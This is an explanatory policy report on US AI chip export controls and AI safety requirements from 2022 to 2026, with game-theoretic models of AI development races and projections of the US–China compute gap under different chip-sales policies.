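# How chip export policy and looser safety rules affect frontier AI development abroad

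## The two policies and how they could reach developers abroad

Two US policies, chip controls and safety requirements, may affect how developers in other countries build artificial intelligence. Chip controls require a licence to export advanced AI chips or give access to them. Safety requirements, set by law or by the company itself, oblige developers to test, report on, secure or hold back models because of severe risks. Since October 2022 successive administrations have tightened chip controls, relaxed them and tightened them again. Federal safety requirements were never heavy, and President Trump removed the main one in January 2025. Much of the argument over both policies is about whether selling fewer chips slows Chinese developers, and whether lighter US rules make developers abroad, especially in China, faster or more careless. The argument is mostly about frontier models, the general-purpose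 AI models at or near the highest capability of their time.

### Why frontier models need so many chips

To train a model, a developer adjusts billions of numerical parameters using an enormous body of data. Nearly all of this work is matrix multiplication. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed for video games, carry out thousands of such multiplications in parallel and have become the standard hardware for AI. A single chip is far too slow for this work, and chips are not improving fast enough to keep up with demand. The paper cites estimates that AI's demand for computing doubles every 6 to 10 months, but finds that the speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs at 16-bit arithmetic doubles every 1.43 years, or about 17 months. In that time, demand grows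 roughly three- to sevenfold. Developers make up much of the difference by buying more chips.

Developers need computing power, or compute, to test and run models as well as to train them. Researchers use a good deal of it on experiments that never become products. Every answer to a user after release also takes compute, so a company with few chips has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model.

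Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of these chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them in Taiwan. A few Korean and American firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. Similarly few firms, including ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, supply the machines for making chips. American law can apply to chips made in Taiwan through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with American technology.

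### How the export rules measure computing power

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export rules, rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers processed. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts now use as a standard unit of computing power, performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, giving it a TPP of 15,832 (989.5 × 16). The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP is the same, so a manufacturer cannot change the rating just by quoting speed at a different precision.

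In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a threshold of 12 million TPP (total processing performance) for the computing power that a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) converts this to 758 Nvidia H100s, at 15,832 TPP each. With Nvidia's newer B300, at roughly 54,000 TPP each, 223 chips reach the threshold.

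A cluster of 758 H100s is very small by frontier standards. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed, a reasonable assumption for a large training run, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in ninety days. The federal reporting duty of 2023, described below, began at 10²⁶ operations, which the same cluster would take more than ten years to perform. TPP also measures only peak speed, not memory or the links between chips, both of which affect how well a large cluster works.

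### Chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022, BIS restricted exports to China of advanced chips, goods for supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. The chip limits covered only chips that combined high speed with a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which kept most of the speed but had slower connections. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap by dropping the connection test. The rule took effect on 16 November 2023, according to National Law Review (2023), and also covered chips exported to third countries for companies headquartered in China. Nvidia then designed the H20, a much slower chip that stayed within the new limits. In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) tightened the controls on chips and equipment and extended them to high-bandwidth memory.

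In its last days, the Biden administration tried to require export licences for advanced chips worldwide. The AI Diffusion Rule of 15 January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and controlled the export of certain model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The rule was meant to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while still letting buyers who accepted security conditions receive chips and models, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* (2025). Small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) per customer per year, or about 1,700 H100s, needed no licence. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.

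Policy towards China itself changed direction twice within 2025. In April the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, and about four months later it allowed them again in exchange for 15 per cent of the proceeds. In December Trump approved sales of the H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and more memory, this time for 25 per cent. The legal form followed on 15 January 2026 in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Until then BIS had reviewed such licences under a presumption of denial. It now decides case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP and below 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, if the exporter meets several conditions:

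- shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers;
- exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them;
- an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of each shipment;
- the buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use.

The presumption of denial stayed in place for Chinese companies' facilities outside China. American officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026. However, the records in EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) are marked "Approved, not shipped".

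All these rules dealt mainly with where a chip goes. A Chinese company could still rent computing power from chips in someone else's data centre, often in a third country, an arrangement known as remote access. BIS (2026) announced a rule against it on 15 November 2026 and, unusually, said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Since 19 November, exporters of advanced chips have needed a licence if they know that the chips will go to a foreign data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit applies to the combined total of linked data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a data centre that already provided that much has 90 days, until 17 February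 2027, to obtain a licence if it wishes to continue. Computing that serves only commercial recommendation systems is exempt.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. The rule formally abolishes the Diffusion Rule, along with the control on model weights. National Law Review (2026) describes this change and new duties for chip factories.

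Two weaknesses may limit the November rule. It does not cover chips inside the United States, so by its terms a Chinese company could still rent them from an American facility. Its legal basis is also open to doubt. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had long advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside export law, and that it had supported a bill to let it regulate such sales. The bill has not become law.

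Congress may go further. Congressional leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, one step above the H200, for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict more chipmaking tools, and the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to be trackable. None had passed by 4 December.

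### Safety requirements since 2023

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It set no standard that a model had to meet before release. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Removing these reporting requirements alone probably saved American developers little time.

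Federal policy then moved partly back. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that, under an order of 2 June 2026, the government asks companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. Companies may decline. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), an article on a small trade site, adds that the order rules out compulsory licensing before release. It also reports that in June the Commerce Department required export licences for two models made by Anthropic, an American developer, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. If that is right, export law served as a safety requirement, but the claim needs better confirmation before anyone relies heavily on it.

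On 29 September 2026, Trump issued an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), and signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. The vice president presented both as a choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The signatories promised internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged what *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (AP, 2026) calls "self-policing". The companies have since pledged to set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026. They want an independent oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026).

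Several states, by contrast, tightened their safety rules. California enacted a law in September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. New York followed in December 2025 with a similar law that takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed legislation too. Building a separate frontier model for each state would be impractical, so these laws matter well beyond the states that passed them. Safety rules have therefore loosened only at the federal level, and the June 2026 order complicates even that description.

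Congress could still change this balance. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) describes a bipartisan House draft, the FRONTIER Act, that would set a federal minimum and generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November 2026, but it is unclear what form their effort on AI will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

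### The routes from American policy to foreign developers

Each policy could change how fast foreign developers work and how safely, and for most combinations there are arguments in both directions.

| | Speed abroad | Safety abroad |
|---|---|---|
| **Tighter chip controls** | Slower through fewer chips; faster later if substitution succeeds | Less capable models can do less harm; scarce compute may crowd out testing; chip access can serve as a bargaining counter |
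| **Looser US safety requirements** | Faster through copying, theft and pressure to race | Worse through imitation of weak rules and pressure to race |

**Fewer chips** is the most direct route. Del Sozzo and colleagues compare the best chip on sale in the United States with the best that China may lawfully buy. When the H20 was China's best option, the US chip had 23.6 times its total processing performance (TPP). Approval of the H200 cut that gap to 3.54-fold. Per dollar, the gap fell from 5.16-fold to 2.57-fold. These ratios compare single chips and assume that controls work and that no other country sells a comparable product. A developer can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them and more electricity. It can also rent or smuggle better ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, attributes nearly half of China's AI computing power to renting and smuggling combined, according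 to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*.

Controls may also cause **substitution**, in which buyers and rivals develop products that Washington cannot withhold. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after which foreign manufacturers marketed satellites free of American parts. He sees the same pattern in Huawei, which shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. This increase is weak evidence that controls caused the growth, because China wanted its own chip industry before 2022 and the increase came just after Washington had relaxed its policy on the H200. Unit counts also don't measure computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Chinese companies like Huawei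 had production capacity equal to 5.3 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 and will have 2.2 per cent in 2027.

They nevertheless doubt that any gap will last, and point to Britain's failure to keep textile machinery from its rivals during the industrial revolution. A supporter of controls can accept that history and still want them. If frontier AI changes a great deal within a few years, a two-year delay may be worthwhile even though substitution eventually ends it. Much of the disagreement is about how long a delay must last to be useful.

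**Copying** links American safety requirements to the speed of AI development abroad. Foreign developers learn from published research, open-weight models (whose trained parameters anyone may download) and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. If lighter requirements bring American models to market sooner, foreign developers can copy them sooner. A requirement to hold back dangerous models would delay that copying.

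**Theft** of model weights is easier when developers secure them poorly. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies, though he cites no documented case. A thief who obtains the weights skips the cost of training, and chip controls then limit only how widely he can run the model. Rules that make developers secure their weights could therefore affect foreign progress more than rules on testing.

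American rules can also spread by imitation. Other governments may copy a reporting requirement that works, or cite light American regulation when they weaken their own laws. Foreign companies that want American customers may adopt American practices even if no law at home requires them.

The last route, **pressure to race**, is the hardest to measure. A developer that expects its rival to release early may cut its own testing short. Chip policy can add to this pressure, since a laboratory that fears losing its supply of chips may hurry, though one that has fallen hopelessly behind may stop competing. Controls may instead give American developers a lead that lets them be more cautious, or give diplomats something to offer in negotiations. Wiblin argues that stronger controls would improve the American position in any negotiation over an AI treaty. Trump resists rules on the industry partly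 because he regards it as critical to global competition, so foreign progress also helps to shape American policy.

### The missing comparison

Measuring a policy's effect requires knowing what would have happened under a different policy, which nobody can observe. Suppose Chinese models trail American ones by six months. Chip controls may have added four months to a lag that would otherwise have been two, or they may have taken a month off a lag that would otherwise have been seven, because the shortage led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently.

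DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, is the usual example. It reportedly trained its well-known models on a few thousand H800s and engineered around the slow connections between them. Del Sozzo and colleagues see this as a case of innovation countering restrictions. The same facts fit equally well with the view that DeepSeek would have built something better, or the same thing earlier, with all the chips it wanted.

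Comparing the periods before and after a rule gives only limited evidence of its effects. Companies stockpile chips when they expect a ban. Some Southeast Asian data centres had already written clauses into their Chinese contracts letting them cut off service if American rules changed, so the November 2026 rule did not surprise everyone. A published rule may also never take effect in practice; Washington never enforced the Diffusion Rule. Policy changes come close together, while models take months to build. BIS published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, and Trump revoked the safety order on 20 January. DeepSeek released R1 that same day, but had trained it before either decision.

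## What models of technology races predict

Economists and political scientists estimate what a different policy would do by making assumptions about what each competitor wants and can do, then calculating how it would behave with more chips or under stricter rules. The numbers in these models are illustrative and shouldn't be read as forecasts. The models are mainly useful for showing under what conditions chip controls or looser safety requirements would raise or lower the risk of a disaster.

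### Racing to the precipice

Much of this work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.8 has a 20 per cent chance of causing one.

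A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage L. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing less than s − L. Winning just below that level is worth almost s − L to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

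s × (1 − e) ≥ s − L, which simplifies to s ≤ L / e.

The leader chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win. This level is L / e, its lead divided by the enmity, or full safety if the lead is at least as large as the enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula but don't mention that the game can have more than one Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither team gains by changing alone). With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety level in equilibrium can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.5. Levels below 0.5 require the follower to cut its own safety so far that it would regret winning. It would be odd for the follower to do that, so 0.5 is the sensible prediction.

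With enmity still at 0.6, a lead of 0.5 gives safety of 0.83 and a lead of 0.1 gives only 0.17. Chip controls that widened the lead from 0.1 to 0.3 would cut the chance of disaster from 83 to 50 per cent, and chip sales that narrowed it again would undo the gain. But controls may also make the two sides more hostile. If the lead grew from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rose from 0.6 to 0.8, safety would stay at 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technology to reduce enmity, which is roughly the opposite of restricting chip exports.

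A researcher testing the model would need to know whether leading developers spend longer on safety testing when their lead grows and cut it short when a rival catches up. Enmity would be much harder to measure.

### A safety floor for the leader

Armstrong and colleagues do not consider regulation, but their payoffs are enough to work out what happens if a government sets a minimum safety level for the leader alone. The following results, which are not in the paper, come from extending the model this way, with the lead kept at 0.3 and enmity at 0.6.

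| Minimum safety for the leader | Winner | Winner's safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | Leader | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | Follower | Just under 0.4 |
| 0.9 | Follower | Just under 0.6 |

A floor of 0.4 has no effect because the leader already chooses 0.5. With a floor of 0.7, the follower can win with any safety level below 0.4. Winning is worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth 0.28 (0.7 × 0.4), so the follower chooses to win and the world ends up less safe than with no floor. The follower also wins with a floor of 0.9, but it doesn't have to cut safety as much to do so, and the world ends up slightly safer than with no floor. Floors between 0.5 and 0.8 make the outcome more dangerous, and floors above 0.8 make it safer.

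Looser American rules could therefore reduce risk, increase it or leave it unchanged, depending on how strict the old rules were. The reporting duties that Trump revoked resemble the floor of 0.4 more than the other floors, because they set no standard for release.

The result changes if the follower faces a floor too. Suppose both teams must keep safety at 0.4 or more. The follower can't undercut a leader at 0.7 without going below 0.4, so the leader can raise its safety from 0.5 to 0.7 and still win. This gain comes entirely from the floor on the follower, because the leader was already above 0.4. In this model, a modest safety law improves safety more when a foreign government enforces it on its own developers than when the leading country adopts it.

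This model assumes that even a small lead wins the race outright, which exaggerates the effect of a minimum safety standard. If a small lead only improved a team's odds, a strict rule would raise the follower's odds without guaranteeing that it wins. The useful evidence would be release dates, which could show whether a binding rule delays American models by more than their lead over foreign ones.

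### Dearer chips and safety spending

Chip controls make computing power scarce or expensive, and safety research needs computing power too. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, study what developers do when its price changes. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety:

- performance = B × (compute for performance)^β
- safety = A × (compute for safety)^α × performance^(−θ)

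Safety here means the odds against a developer causing a disaster. A and B measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of work improves with more compute. The key parameter, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its performance as a share of all developers' combined performance.

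When compute becomes more expensive, developers buy less of it for both safety and performance. Spending less on safety makes a disaster more likely, but weaker systems are easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues find that, for identical competitors, the second effect is larger only if θ is greater than α / β. If α and β are both 0.5, the threshold is 1. Suppose a developer with safety odds of 4 to 1 halves both kinds of spending. Its odds improve to about 4.8 to 1 if θ is 1.5, but fall to about 3.4 to 1 if θ is 0.5. A general shortage of chips could therefore make development safer or more dangerous.

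Chip controls favour one side rather than making chips scarce for everyone, and their effect depends on how large the advantage is. If compute gets slightly cheaper for a single developer, safety usually falls, because the developer spends much of its saving on performance. If compute gets cheap enough, rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be very careful. A moderate advantage can therefore be worse for safety than no advantage or an overwhelming one. This raises a concern about selling China chips that are good but not the best, although the paper models lower compute prices for the favoured side and does not model export limits directly.

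The effect of help also depends on which developer receives it. When θ, the degree of conflict between safety and performance, is low, both developers are willing to invest in safety, but helping the more productive one pushes its rival to cut corners. When θ is high, helping the more productive developer is better than helping its rival, because it relieves the pressure on the likely winner. In one set of calculations, helping neither was best at the highest values of θ. If American developers are the more productive, the case for chip controls is stronger when safety and performance conflict sharply.

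Jensen and colleagues find that favouring the more careful developer is reliably better only if its rival is much more inclined to think safety is easy and the loser of the race cannot cause a disaster. If the developers' attitudes differ only slightly, the help can backfire. This matters for export controls because their supporters often assume that American developers are more careful.

These findings are weaker than mathematical proofs because the equations were too complex to solve exactly, and each claim was checked by computer at a limited number of parameter values. The modeled developers also choose only once and cannot leave the race. Estimating θ would require records of how much compute developers use for safety as their AI models improve, and how that amount changes when chips become scarce.

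### When safer technology leads to more risk

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe argue in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022) that better safety methods may not reduce risk, because developers can respond by deploying more dangerous systems. They call this risk compensation.

Suppose a government can deploy a modest system with a 5 per cent chance of disaster or a powerful one with a 20 per cent chance, and it chooses the modest one. Researchers then reduce the risk of the powerful system to 12 per cent. If the government now decides the extra power is worth the risk and switches, the chance of disaster rises from 5 to 12 per cent, even though the powerful system has become safer. Further research would have to bring that system's risk below 5 per cent to make disaster less likely than it was at the start.

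The argument that safer technology can increase risk applies only while competitors are holding back their riskiest systems. If they already deploy those systems, safer technology lowers the risk. The argument gives some reason for caution about sharing partial safety advances with a rival, but little support for cutting safety requirements in general. Researchers could test it by checking whether developers release stronger models sooner than planned after their safeguards improve, and whether serious incidents then become more or less common.

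The same paper also suggests that chip controls can increase risk. When hostility is moderate, or the follower is far behind, the follower waits until it has caught up to deploy a risky technology, so keeping it behind makes everyone safer. When hostility is high and the follower is behind but still capable, it gambles on deploying early, and the shared risk would fall if it caught up. This is nearly the reverse of what Armstrong and colleagues found, where a larger lead never makes the outcome worse. Chip controls may therefore be most harmful when they leave a hostile rival close enough to gamble.

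There is a little experimental evidence that falling behind makes people take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps but increased their chance of losing the prize. Players made more unsafe choices when they were behind. Other things being equal, the odds of an unsafe choice were also almost twice as high after the opponent had made one.

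The evidence is limited. The experimenters planned to test whether higher risk or a player's attitude to risk changed behaviour, and found no support for either effect. They examined race position only afterwards, and being ahead had a statistically significant effect in only one of their two main calculations. The players were also individuals risking a small prize, with no board, government or safety team to restrain them.

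### Followers that learn from the leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds copying, which none of these models includes. In its model, the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader has discovered. The further behind the follower is, the more it can absorb. If the leader stops, copying slows as the gap closes, so the follower takes longer to catch up than the length of its initial lag. In the paper's main example, the follower is six months behind when the leader stops but takes twelve months to catch up. Copying supplies 81 per cent of its progress at the start.

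Gan calculates that percentage from a scenario rather than measuring it. The scenario comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which proposed a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about twelve. In a simplified version of the model, a four-month lag implies that copying supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lag implies 58 per cent.

The simplified formula can be used to roughly estimate the effects of policy. Halving either the pace of the follower's own research or the rate at which it copies would extend the catch-up time from 12 to about 16 months. Chip controls mainly affect the follower's own research. Gan assumes that four times as much compute only doubles the pace of research, so controls would have to remove three-quarters of the follower's research compute to halve that pace. If the follower instead had as much compute as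 the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

In Gan's model, some safety requirements lower the world's chance of a catastrophe and others raise it. A twelve-month pause by the leader alone cuts that chance from 80 to 29 per cent, almost as much as a pause by both sides. The leader uses the time to learn how to make its systems safe, and the follower does not overtake it. But some rules that slow the leader gradually, including a monthly ceiling on risk, reduce the leader's own chance of catastrophe while raising the world's. These rules delay the leader mostly late in the race, when the follower can catch up and build very capable systems of its own.

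In this model, looser rules are thus not necessary to keep the lead unless the follower's own research is much stronger than Gan assumes. The best test would be to see how much Chinese progress slowed if American developers kept their strongest models private. The sharper the slowdown, the more that progress depends on copying rather than on chips and domestic research.

### Three assumptions that decide the answer

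Models of AI races differ on whether safety work slows developers down. Armstrong and colleagues assume that every gain in safety does. *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that safe developers both spend more and move more slowly. Jensen and colleagues allow for the opposite case, in which only safe systems sell, as with self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they crashed often. Where safety and performance go together, developers do much of the safety work without being told to, and looser rules change little. Cheap compute also makes such developers safer, which weakens the safety argument for chip controls. Each relationship probably holds for some kinds of safety work. Customers will pay for a model that follows instructions, but they gain nothing directly from a month's delay to test whether it could help someone build a weapon. Measurements of how much safety work holds developers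 back, which a later section examines, therefore matter to the argument over looser rules.

**Armstrong and colleagues explicitly assume that only the winner can cause a disaster.** In their example with a lead of 0.3, the leader has a safety level of 0.5 and the follower, just behind, has only 0.2. If each team could independently cause a disaster, and neither changed its behaviour, the chance of avoiding one would be 10 per cent (0.5 × 0.2) instead of 50. Gan's results are just as sensitive to this assumption. With a 24-month pause by both countries, the chance of catastrophe is 7 per cent if the first to finish somehow ends the danger from the other, but 79 per cent if the follower can still cause one afterwards.

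Developers that lose the race can probably still cause harm. A developer in second place can release a model that helps criminals attack computer systems, and an open-weight release can't be recalled. This strengthens the case for chip controls that weaken the follower's models and for helping the follower with safety. It counts against relying on American safety rules alone. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's effect on safety grows relative to the winner's. Records of which developers' models contribute to serious incidents, and how far those developers were from the frontier, would help settle how much this matters.

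The formula L / e works only if each side knows who is ahead. For two teams with an enmity of 0.6 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 67 per cent chance of disaster when both teams know both capabilities. The chance is 75 per cent when each team knows only its own capability, and 50 per cent when neither team knows either capability. Complete ignorance is safest because no team learns that it is weak or that a rival is close.

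Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that rivals compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. On balance, races are safer when rivals know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory.

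Knowing whether a rival has stopped may matter more than knowing how capable it is. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would each stop at a dangerous point if the other did. When each sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop in time. If the news arrives too slowly, or neither trusts the other to be rational, they can race until disaster is certain. More openness isn't always better, because a firm that expects quick news may wait for its rival to stop first.

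This gives reporting requirements a benefit that is absent from the other models, but only if the information reaches the rival. The reporting requirement that Trump revoked sent test results to the American government, so Chinese developers would have learned little from it. Public estimates of the gap between American and Chinese AI models come mostly from benchmark scores, which don't cover unreleased models. A useful test would compare developers' behavior before and after they learn that a rival is closer than they had thought.

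## Projections of computing power under different sales policies

In theoretical models of AI races, safety depends partly on the size of the leader's advantage, but these models don't estimate how much of an advantage chip controls provide. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tight controls, published two such estimates in late 2025, while the Trump administration was deciding which Nvidia chips China could buy. In October, *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues, 2025) examined the B30A, a slower version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips that the company planned for China. In December, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Khan, Burga and colleagues, 2025) examined the older H200 and H100. Both reports compare the computing power that the US and China would gain from chips made in 2026.

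### How the October projection works

Adamson and colleagues first estimate 2026 production of American-designed chips. They work out Nvidia's 2025 output from its revenue and add the chips already installed, which gives a stock equal to 3.34 million B300s, Nvidia's best chip at the time. They assume this stock will grow 2.3-fold in 2026, which requires another 4.34 million. Nvidia uses about 63 per cent of the packaging capacity on which nearly all American AI chips depend, so they divide by 0.63 to get 6.89 million for the whole industry, or 26.1 million H100-equivalents. American companies get three-quarters of the chips that do not go to China.

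The projection for Chinese production averages two outside forecasts of Huawei's output, one 2.6 times the other, and adds 50% for Huawei's domestic rivals, for a total of about 630,000 H100-equivalents. With no exports or smuggling, American companies would gain 31 times as much computing power as China (19.6 million H100-equivalents versus 630,000). High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck in Chinese production. China's estimated 2026 output of it would be enough for only 275,000 of Huawei's 910C chips.

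Price matters more than the speed of a single chip, because a buyer can make up for slow chips by connecting more of them. The B30A was reportedly half as fast as the B300 at about half the price. Matching a B300 cluster would take twice as many B30As and twice as much networking equipment, but Adamson and colleagues estimate that the B30A cluster would cost only about 20 per cent more. They expect the Chinese government to cover the difference if necessary.

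The projections also differ in how much China buys. The lower figure, 26 per cent of Nvidia's planned output, matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. The higher figure of 45 per cent assumes that China stockpiles chips as it did chipmaking equipment in 2024. In the most permissive case, China buys 45 per cent of the whole American industry's output, including chips from Google and Amazon, which normally rent out their chips instead of selling them.

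The projections also account for whether Chinese purchases displace American ones. If factories can expand production, American companies get as many chips as they would have without sales to China, but if factories are already at capacity, every chip sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers.

| Chips reaching China in 2026 | US advantage if factories can expand | US advantage if they cannot |
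|---|---|---|
| No exports, no smuggling | 31 | 31 |
| No exports, 4% of US output smuggled | 11.7 | 11.2 |
| 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 45% of all US companies' planned output | 1.6 | China ahead by 1.1 |

(For the 1.6 result, Adamson and colleagues give the share of planned output as 31 per cent, but their ratio only works with 45.)

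The headline comparison, a US advantage over China in computing power of 31 times without exports and less than 4 times with B30A sales, exaggerates the effect of the sales because it assumes that a ban would end smuggling. If smuggling continues, the advantage under a ban is 11 or 12 times. The smuggling estimate is weak because it is based on another think tank's figure of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 and on the assumptions that all of them were H100s and that smugglers will take the same share of output in 2026. If the estimate is roughly right, smuggling would bring China more computing power than its own chip industry.

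### The H200 projection

Khan and colleagues use most of the same method, but comparing the H200 with Blackwell chips is harder because Blackwell chips can calculate with 4-bit numbers, while the H200 needs at least 8 bits. The B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, but in late 2025 developers had barely begun to use that extra speed.

Without exports or smuggling, the American advantage in computing power is 21-fold if everyone calculates with 8-bit numbers. Khan and colleagues count 70 per cent of American computing power as able to benefit from 4-bit calculation. Tripling the speed of that part multiplies the American total by 2.4 and raises the advantage to 49-fold, with no change in the number of chips.

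An H200 cluster costs about 50 per cent more than a B300 cluster with the same 8-bit training speed, so Chinese buyers would get roughly 70 per cent as much computing power for their money. With 4-bit training they would get about 20 per cent as much. The projection also allows for up to $15 billion in Chinese subsidies and for continued smuggling of Blackwell chips.

| Calculation format | US advantage with no exports or smuggling | US advantage with unlimited H200 sales |
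|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 21 | 4.0 to 1.3 |
| 4-bit where possible | 49 | 6.7 to 2.1 |

The lower figures in each range are based on higher Chinese purchases. One sentence in the December report gives the range for 4-bit calculation as 4.0 to 1.3, but this must be a mistake, because 4-bit calculation favours the United States. The results apply equally to the H100.

### Turning a ratio into time

A compute ratio can be converted into time by asking how long ago the leader had as much computing power as the follower has now. If the leader's computing power is R times the follower's and grows by a factor of g each year, the gap in years, t, satisfies g^t = R. Taking logarithms gives

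t = log R / log g.

The projections depend on how fast the compute used to train frontier models grows. The table assumes it grows by a factor of 4.2 each year, and includes a slower and a faster rate for comparison.

| US advantage | Gap at 4.2 times a year | Gap at 3 times a year | Gap at 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 2.4 years | 3.1 years | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 1.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |
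| 4 | 1.0 year | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |

At a growth rate of 4.2 times a year, halving the ratio shortens the lead by about six months, whether the ratio falls from 32 to 16 or from 4 to 2. Large errors in the ratio therefore cause fairly small errors in the estimated lead. Advantages of 21 and 49 times correspond to leads of 2.1 and 2.7 years. China's advantage of 1.1 times in the most permissive case would be a lead of less than a month.

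The conversion is rough, partly because the projections count only chips added in one year, while developers also use chips they already have. Adamson and colleagues put the American advantage in existing AI supercomputers at about five to one. Suppose the American stock grew 2.3-fold in 2026, as they assume for Nvidia's chips worldwide. If the United States added 31 times as much as China, its advantage in total stock would reach 9.5 to one by the end of the year, equivalent to a lead of 1.6 years. If it added only 4 times as much, the advantage would be 4.4 to one, equivalent to a lead of 1.0 year. One year of B30A sales would shorten the American lead by about half a year, not the 1.4 years calculated from the additions alone. The lead would shrink further if sales continued.

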